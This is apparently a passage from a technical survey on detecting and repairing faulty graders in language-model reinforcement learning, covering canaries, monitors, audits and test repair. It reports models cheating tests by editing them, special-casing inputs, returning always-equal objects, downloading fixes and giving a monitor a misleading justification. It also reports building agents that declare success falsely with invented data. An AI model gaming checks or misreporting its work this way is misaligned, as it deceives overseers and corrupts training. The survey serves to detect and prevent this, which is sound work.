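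For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran the gold solution and an empty patch against the altered tests and discarded any task that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The final sets had both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 tasks from the hard part of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. In the main experiments, their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5 passed.

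| Source of tasks | Change to tests | Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Conflicting | Strict, with an option to flag the task and quit | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | One-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
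| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |

Some models edited the tests. Others recognized the test inputs, counted calls so that the same input could give different results, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. GPT-5's results varied widely, which shows that a canary pass rate depends on the instructions and the environment as well as the model.

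Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still use the other tricks. These models had already been trained, so the results don't show how often a policy would learn such tricks during training. Many training environments hide their tests, so engineers should expect few canary passes there and investigate any that occur.

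Canaries shouldn't contribute to the policy's updates, because GRPO would reinforce any successful cheating. Wahi also recommends reporting canary results separately from the main score and treating a pass as a warning rather than proof of cheating, since coincidence, an ambiguous task or an unrelated grader bug can also cause a pass.

A lack of passes is limited evidence too. If the policy makes one attempt at each of 50 canaries and none pass, the pass rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. An exploit can also fail to work on any of the canaries, as Wahi notes. In the example above, canaries made from the other 870 tasks would have revealed nothing, because their graders check each test.

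### A plateau from self-generated tasks

Unsolvable tasks can enter a training set during a run. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote questions, answered them by searching Wikipedia, and judged the answers.

The question writer's reward was the entropy of the judge's scores, which is highest when the judge accepts half the answers and zero when it accepts all or none. This was meant to produce questions that the policy could sometimes answer. With a reliable judge, an unsolvable question should get zero reward, because the judge would reject every answer.

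Sun and colleagues then ran the training without updating the judge. Over the first cycles, the questions became harder and the policy improved. By the third cycle, the question writer was producing questions that were extremely hard or impossible to answer. The judge scored them effectively at random, and the resulting mix of passes and failures earned the question writer a high reward. The policy couldn't learn from these questions, and its test accuracy levelled off.

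A better test for this fault is to have the judge score the same answer several times. Counting groups with identical rewards would not have revealed it, because random scores vary within a group even when every answer is wrong.

Training the judge as well greatly reduced the problem, and the policy kept improving for longer. Its accuracy rose further when the researchers trained the judge on a small amount of real data in the third cycle. These results are good evidence that the judge was limiting progress, but weaker evidence that unsolvable questions were the only reason, because a better judge also improves the rewards on solvable ones.

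The rewards also fell sharply whenever training switched between roles, even in the early cycles when learning was going well. The researchers attribute these drops to the policy facing harder questions and the question writer facing a stronger policy. An engineer who didn't know the schedule could have mistaken the drops for a fault.

### How well detectors work

Several studies have tested whether software can find exploits. Wang and colleagues tested a language-model agent on the six runs in which a policy had exploited a planted judge bias. They gave the agent only the training steps, prompts, outputs, scores and grading criteria. It compared early and late outputs, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often that shortcut appeared, and narrowed down the step where it began.

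The best version of the detector found all six exploits and estimated when they started to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed all three exploits on the health-advice tasks. General coding agents also found all six, but their estimates of the starting step were less reliable. One put the start of an exploit at step 158, when the reference was step 460. The comparison included only runs with an exploit, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would raise false alarms on runs without exploits.

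Comparing attempts also helped in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite. A language model that saw ten coding attempts together scored 0.63 on a combined measure of detection accuracy, up from 0.45. It still did poorly on exploits that depended on the meaning of the code.

Judging single attempts is especially difficult on large repositories. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to detect cheating in attempts that had passed their impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86–89% on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, a model had to stop a database tool from using outdated setting names. The model kept giving those names priority, as the altered test required, and the monitor accepted its claim that this was for backward compatibility.

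Extra tests produce both false failures and false passes. In *EvilGenie* (2025), some honest solutions passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and some agents passed the hidden tests without solving the problem.

*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, when detectable exploitation will begin under a new training recipe and which prompts are likely to start it, based on how exploits spread in earlier runs. Engineers could inspect those prompts first.

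### Errors that leave no mark on the curve

Some errors produce neither a plateau nor a jump. If a grader accepts 10% of bad attempts and rejects 10% of good ones, the errors cancel out when the true pass rate is 0.50. The mean reward is then also 0.50, even though one in ten verdicts is wrong.

A steady rate of false positives is hard to see for a similar reason. In Zhang's experiment with weak Python tests, for example, the curve had no sudden rise to investigate.

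A policy can also switch to an exploit on tasks it already solves properly. Both approaches earn a reward of 1, so the mean reward stays the same while the intended reward falls. In the bug-fixing example, this could happen if the policy started using the early exit on tasks from the same supplier that it had been solving properly.

The curve also leaves out anything the grader doesn't check. A patch may pass every test but open a security hole, and a math answer may be correct despite faulty reasoning. If the designer cares about security or sound reasoning, these attempts are false positives, but they receive the same reward as good work. Engineers can find them only by reading attempts or using a grader that checks the missing requirement.

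## Procedures for auditing and repairing tasks

Some grader errors never show up in a reward curve, so teams also have to test the tasks themselves. Ideally they do this before training, so that no policy learns from the errors. The table lists the checks roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Check before training | Required result | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the gold solution several times | Full reward every time | Unsolvable tasks, flaky tests |
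| Submit empty, constant, random and always-fail attempts | Reward near zero | Weak tests, high scores for constant answers |
| Compare the prompt with the tests | Neither demands something the other leaves out | Unstated requirements, gaps in the tests |
| Grade several different correct solutions | Full reward | Overly strict tests |
| Grade deliberately wrong solutions | No reward | Exploitable errors |
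| Have a strong model attempt the task | Some genuine passes | Missing tools, blocked websites |

### Gold solutions and empty attempts

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such checks for a large training run. The company collected several million tasks for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, and kept nearly one million. For command-line tasks, the gold solution had to earn a reward of 1 in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to earn 0 in all five. Five runs catch most badly unreliable tests, but even ten would miss many that fail only occasionally.

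Time limits for competitive programming problems often assume a fast language such as C++, which can make a problem impossible to solve in Python. Reflection timed reference solutions in Python and found that only 70% of its problems were suitable for Python.

Engineers should test a grader by submitting a copy of the input as well as running a script that does nothing, because the script won't reveal every easy way to score. In a chemistry environment from *Avalon-M1*, the policy had to propose starting materials for a given product, and the grader measured how closely they resembled the true ones. Submitting the product itself scored 0.67, while genuine but wrong attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

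Dan and colleagues confirmed that the gold solution passes and an empty patch fails on all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, but these checks did not rule out tests that accept wrong patches. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write wrong patches that would pass on 100 of the tasks, once seeing only what the solver sees and once after reading the tests. On 23 tasks, at least one wrong patch passed. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Language models, not people, judged the patches wrong, but on each of the 23 tasks a wrong patch also failed an extra test that the gold solution passed.

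### Comparing the prompt with the tests

Reflection put its bug-fixing tasks through two rounds of review by language models. In the stricter round, a model judged whether a solver could work out every tested requirement from the prompt and the repository, whether the tests enforced what the prompt asked for, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. The model didn't see the gold solution, because that solution contains information a solver lacks. It made each judgment three times, and a single unfavorable one removed the task.

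This rule removes some sound tasks as well as broken ones. If each of the nine answers had an independent 5% chance of wrongly marking a sound task as broken, the review would discard 37% of sound tasks. Errors on the same task are probably correlated, which would lower the figure. A company with millions of candidate tasks can accept such losses more easily than a team with a few hundred.

The revision of SWE-Bench Pro required each prompt to state any behaviour that the gold solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the gold solution implements it.

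### Trying different solutions

A careful reader can miss an assumption hidden in the tests, so it helps to run the tests on a second correct solution. Reflection had AI agents look for tasks where the prompt allows several reasonable solutions but the tests accept only some of them. Where practical, the agent wrote one of the alternatives and ran the tests on it. On the pylint task, for example, an agent could write a correct patch with a different function name and see it fail the tests.

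For this check, Dan and colleagues gave each edited prompt to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold solution, and kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed. One pass is limited evidence, though. If the tests reject half of all correct solutions, one correct solution has a 50% chance of passing, while three independent correct solutions have a 12.5% chance of all passing.

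Another of Reflection's agents looked for weak tests. It wrote down the prompt's requirements before it saw the hidden tests, checked whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and then tried to pass the tests with incomplete work. For terminal tasks, the company gave an attacking agent a list of known exploits and removed every task the agent beat.

An agent trying to cheat a grader looks for shortcuts, so it may not notice that the grader is too tolerant. Rajan therefore took correct outputs for 40 science tasks and, without using a language model, corrupted them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One of them checked only the row count and minimum value of each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the minima were missing. An AI agent had tried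 and failed to cheat four of these five graders.

### Environments that agents build and audit

Agents can also build the environments. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes a system that turned 200 software applications into environments for agents that use a mouse and keyboard. One agent installs the software, loads data into it, and collects screenshots and logs as evidence that the setup works. A second agent compares this evidence with a checklist and sends the first a list of faults to fix.

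The second agent is necessary because the first often declares success too early. It may leave the software on a setup screen or fill it with invented data. In a comparison on 10 applications, the audit found all critical faults even when the same model did both the building and the auditing. Using a different model as auditor revealed 2.1 more faults per environment on average, mostly minor or moderate ones. In one medical laboratory program, the builder's own model accepted the patient records as realistic. The other model read the setup script and found that the records were made up, although comments in the script listed public health agencies as the source.

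A cheaper model then wrote thousands of tasks without running them. The system launched each task and had a model check whether the opening screen matched the task description. Of the tasks written with tested examples as a guide, 88.9% passed, compared with 55.2% of those written without examples. The check covers only the starting state, so a task can pass it and still be unsolvable or have a faulty grader.

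Aggarwal and colleagues tested the graders separately by comparing their verdicts with human ones on 60 attempts. A model that used a checklist and the correct answers agreed with people 93.3% of the time, and a model that gave one overall verdict agreed 81.7% of the time. Model-written scripts agreed only 43.3% of the time, mainly because the scripts couldn't read the output files. They used the environments to fine-tune a small model on successful attempts, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit grader errors than reinforcement learning does.

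### Finding wrong answer keys

For questions with fixed answers, teams can look for those that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones. Reflection removed mathematics and science questions with this pattern because a wrong answer key could explain it. It also had several models solve questions independently and kept a question only if their answers agreed with the key.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions from the same set of results. In the version used here, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

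P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. On a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, strong models' answers rarely match it, so d is close to 0.

The test has three steps:

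1. Estimate each model's ability from questions on which stronger models do better.
2. Keep these abilities fixed and fit the curve for each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0.
3. Calculate how well each curve explains the answers, as an average log-likelihood per model, and flag the question if the curve with d = 0 fits better.

Suppose half the models are weak and match the key 70% of the time, and half are strong and match it 10% of the time. With d = 1 the curve can't fall, so its best fit is about 40% for every model, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.67. With d = 0 the curve can fall from 70% to 10%, which gives −0.47. The difference of 0.20 is positive, so the test flags the question.

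Land and Bikel applied the test to the answers of 114 models on about 21,000 multiple-choice questions, and it flagged 874 of the questions. Of the 200 flagged questions with the highest scores, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions.

These precision figures come from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, so they measure agreement with models rather than with human experts. The test also relies on strong models disagreeing with the answer key, so if they all share a mistake, both the test and GPT-5.4 could mark a correct answer key as wrong.

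Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models gave answers that differed from the key is simpler and did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Both methods need results from many models, and having 114 models answer 21,000 questions produces about 2.4 million answers. The statistical test also leaves out questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, including questions that every model got wrong, which are especially likely to look unsolvable in training.

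A team should avoid checking answer keys with models trained on those keys, because such models can agree with the wrong ones, so the errors go unnoticed. One reward model agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because its training data overlapped with the benchmarks.

### Auditing a run while it trains

A policy will try things that no reviewer thought of, so audits have to continue during training. The engineers behind *Avalon-M1* ran an audit every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 environments. For each session they extracted every tool result, reward and error, along with the reason the session ended. They then made four kinds of checks:

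- **Rules that must hold everywhere.** No session should have two final results, accept a result after it has ended, or receive an infinite or undefined reward.
- **Failure rates.** The engineers counted the sessions that each environment lost to crashes and other infrastructure faults.
- **Suspicious tool calls.** They searched for commands that read grader files, look up later versions of a repository, download from code-hosting sites or scan the test files.
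- **Score clusters and best sessions.** Many sessions with exactly the same score usually mean that a constant answer is earning reward. For the three best sessions in each environment, the engineers rebuilt the submitted work from its edit history and checked what it did.

They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything. Checking the best sessions across 147 environments means examining up to 441 pieces of work per round, which a team can do with automated help.

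Reflection also checked attempts as they came in. For software tasks, a model judge examined each patch that passed the tests, and the trainer counted the patch as a failure if the judge identified it as cheating. Other judges examined groups in which every attempt had failed, to separate hard tasks from broken ones. The company also looked for nearly identical patches with different grades, which can indicate a flaky test. It monitored the policy's written reasoning for signs of cheating but didn't penalize the reasoning directly.

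Deciding what to do when a check itself fails is difficult. Auriel W recommends that an environment report an error at once instead of silently returning a default value, because losing an episode is better than training on a false one. But in *Avalon-M1*, the agents controlled the sandbox. If a failed check always produced an error, an agent could have avoided being graded by disabling a security check. The engineers therefore recorded the failed check and graded the session anyway.

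Closing one loophole can also lead the policy to exploit another. When agents could no longer find fixes in a repository's history, they downloaded them from GitHub. Some tasks need network access, so instead of turning it off, the engineers enforced rules outside the sandbox that allow or block particular sites, paths and types of request. The rules had to cover package registries too, because Go's public registry can supply later versions of a task's own repository.

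### Scoring that gives no credit for guessing

*Chance-corrected scoring* repairs graders that reward constant answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 shaders, 93 should fail to compile. The table compares the share of correct verdicts with Youden's J, calculated as before.

| Compiler | Invalid shaders rejected | Valid shaders accepted | Share correct | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 93 of 93 | 0 of 7 | 0.93 | 0 |
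| Unfinished but genuine | 70 of 93 | 4 of 7 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Perfect | 93 of 93 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward were the share of correct verdicts, GRPO would push the policy away from the genuine compiler and towards the one that rejects everything, whereas using J as the reward would push it towards the genuine compiler instead.

The correction works poorly if one class has few examples. Each valid shader here changes J by 0.14, so a compiler that guesses at random scores 0 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The best of eight such compilers would often score above 0.2 by chance, and GRPO would reinforce it. Adding more valid shaders would reduce this noise.

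For scores without two classes, such as the error of a statistical model, *Avalon-M1* recommends setting zero at the score of a trivial attempt. Subtracting that score has no effect on GRPO by itself, because GRPO already subtracts the group mean. The subtraction helps if the grader also raises negative results to zero. Weak but honest attempts then tie with the trivial one instead of scoring below it, and only attempts that beat it score above zero. The engineers also kept permanent tests that submit trivial attempts and check that these still score about zero.

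### Repairing weak tests

A language model can write new tests for a task that accepts wrong patches, but its tests need checking too. Rajan built a repair loop for 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

1. A model writes a test that should fail on a known wrong patch.
2. The system runs the test on the gold solution, discards it if the gold solution fails, and asks for another.
3. A model judge decides whether the remaining tests would block the wrong patch.

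The second step was essential because 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed the gold solution. The third step was unreliable. The first version of the paper reported nine of the 11 tasks as repaired, but that count relied on the judge. Rajan later ran the tests on the wrong patches. Three of the 11 tasks had never accepted a wrong patch, which left eight to repair. In a run without the second step, the judge reported seven of the eight as repaired, and execution confirmed only one. With the second step, the judge reported five and execution confirmed two. Because of a software error, the model in that run wrote its tests against patches that mostly differed from the ones Rajan used to check the repairs, so that run isn't a fair test of the loop.

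Across all the runs, 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch could be checked by running the code, and only 31 of those were correct. A test can accept the gold solution and still be useless because it also accepts the wrong patch.

In a later version, Rajan counted a repair only if the system ran the new test and the gold solution passed while the wrong patch failed. That version produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the fine-tuning data for SWE-agent-LM-32B. Such a test blocks one known mistake, so other wrong patches may still pass. It may also reject correct patches that differ from the gold solution, so engineers should repeat the check with different solutions after every repair.

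The computing costs are small. Model calls cost $3.60 for the repair loop with the gold-solution check and $2.51 for an audit of 400 rewarded attempts from another dataset. Human review costs much more. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, reviewing a task costs about $200, as much as the cheapest new tasks.

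### Repair, drop or down-weight

Whether a task is worth repairing depends largely on the kind of error. Adding a missing requirement to a prompt may take one sentence. Fixing weak tests requires writing new ones, and Dan and colleagues' engineers discarded nearly all the tasks with that problem. Reflection removed many faulty tasks but rewrote science questions that didn't specify units or precision, because a short addition made their answers easy to grade.

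Dropping every task that no model has solved is quick but can remove many valid tasks. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, 300 had never been passed, and an audit suggested that 120 of those were broken. Dropping all 300 would also remove about 180 valid tasks, probably the hardest in the set. Reflection discarded terminal tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly, but acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is broken.

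Which tasks this filter removes depends on the model used. At the start of Beam's training, the policy reliably solved about 10% of the competitive programming problems, and by the end about 70%. A filter based on the starting policy might have removed problems that the policy later learned to solve. A more careful approach is to set unsolved tasks aside, keep those that a person has solved from the prompt alone, and retest the rest with stronger models.

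Down-weighting a task makes its updates smaller without changing their direction. This can be reasonable if a task has occasional random errors or if reviewers disagree about its prompt. It works poorly when the answer key is wrong or the test is exploitable, because the policy still learns the wrong behaviour, only more slowly. Reflection removed knowledge-work tasks with credible exploits from training until it had repaired and rechecked them.

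Stricter grading can also make the signal worse. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.90. A stricter suite accepts 2% of wrong patches but rejects 15% of correct ones, which lowers J to 0.83. The original suite is better if the errors are random, but the stricter one may still be safer if the 10% comes from a trick that the policy can learn.

Security checks can have the same problem. The safeguards in *Avalon-M1* blocked some honest programs, and the paper concludes that teams should measure false alarms on real attempts and that an environment should be able to reverse a block when it checks again.

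### Comparing curves after a repair

A repair can move the reward curve even if the policy stays the same. To measure the change, engineers can grade one stored set of attempts with both versions of the grader. Suppose these attempts score 0.55 with the old grader and 0.47 with the new one. If the reward from the new grader is 0.50 a hundred steps later, the curve appears to have fallen by 0.05, but reward measured with the new grader has risen by 0.03.

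The correction applies only to the policy that produced those attempts. If an earlier policy used the exploit less often, the repair would change its score by a different amount. Engineers who want to redraw the whole curve therefore need stored attempts from several points in the run. They also need to save the final files or sandbox state, because a transcript may not be enough to regrade an attempt.

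Tasks can also change during a run. Reflection changed Beam's mix of training data five times and introduced harder software tasks after 83% of the run. The company tracked progress on a fixed set of benchmarks, which it kept out of the training data and always ran with the same settings. A team that repairs its training tasks can track progress the same way on a small audited set, as long as it leaves that set's graders unchanged or regrades every checkpoint after fixing a grader.
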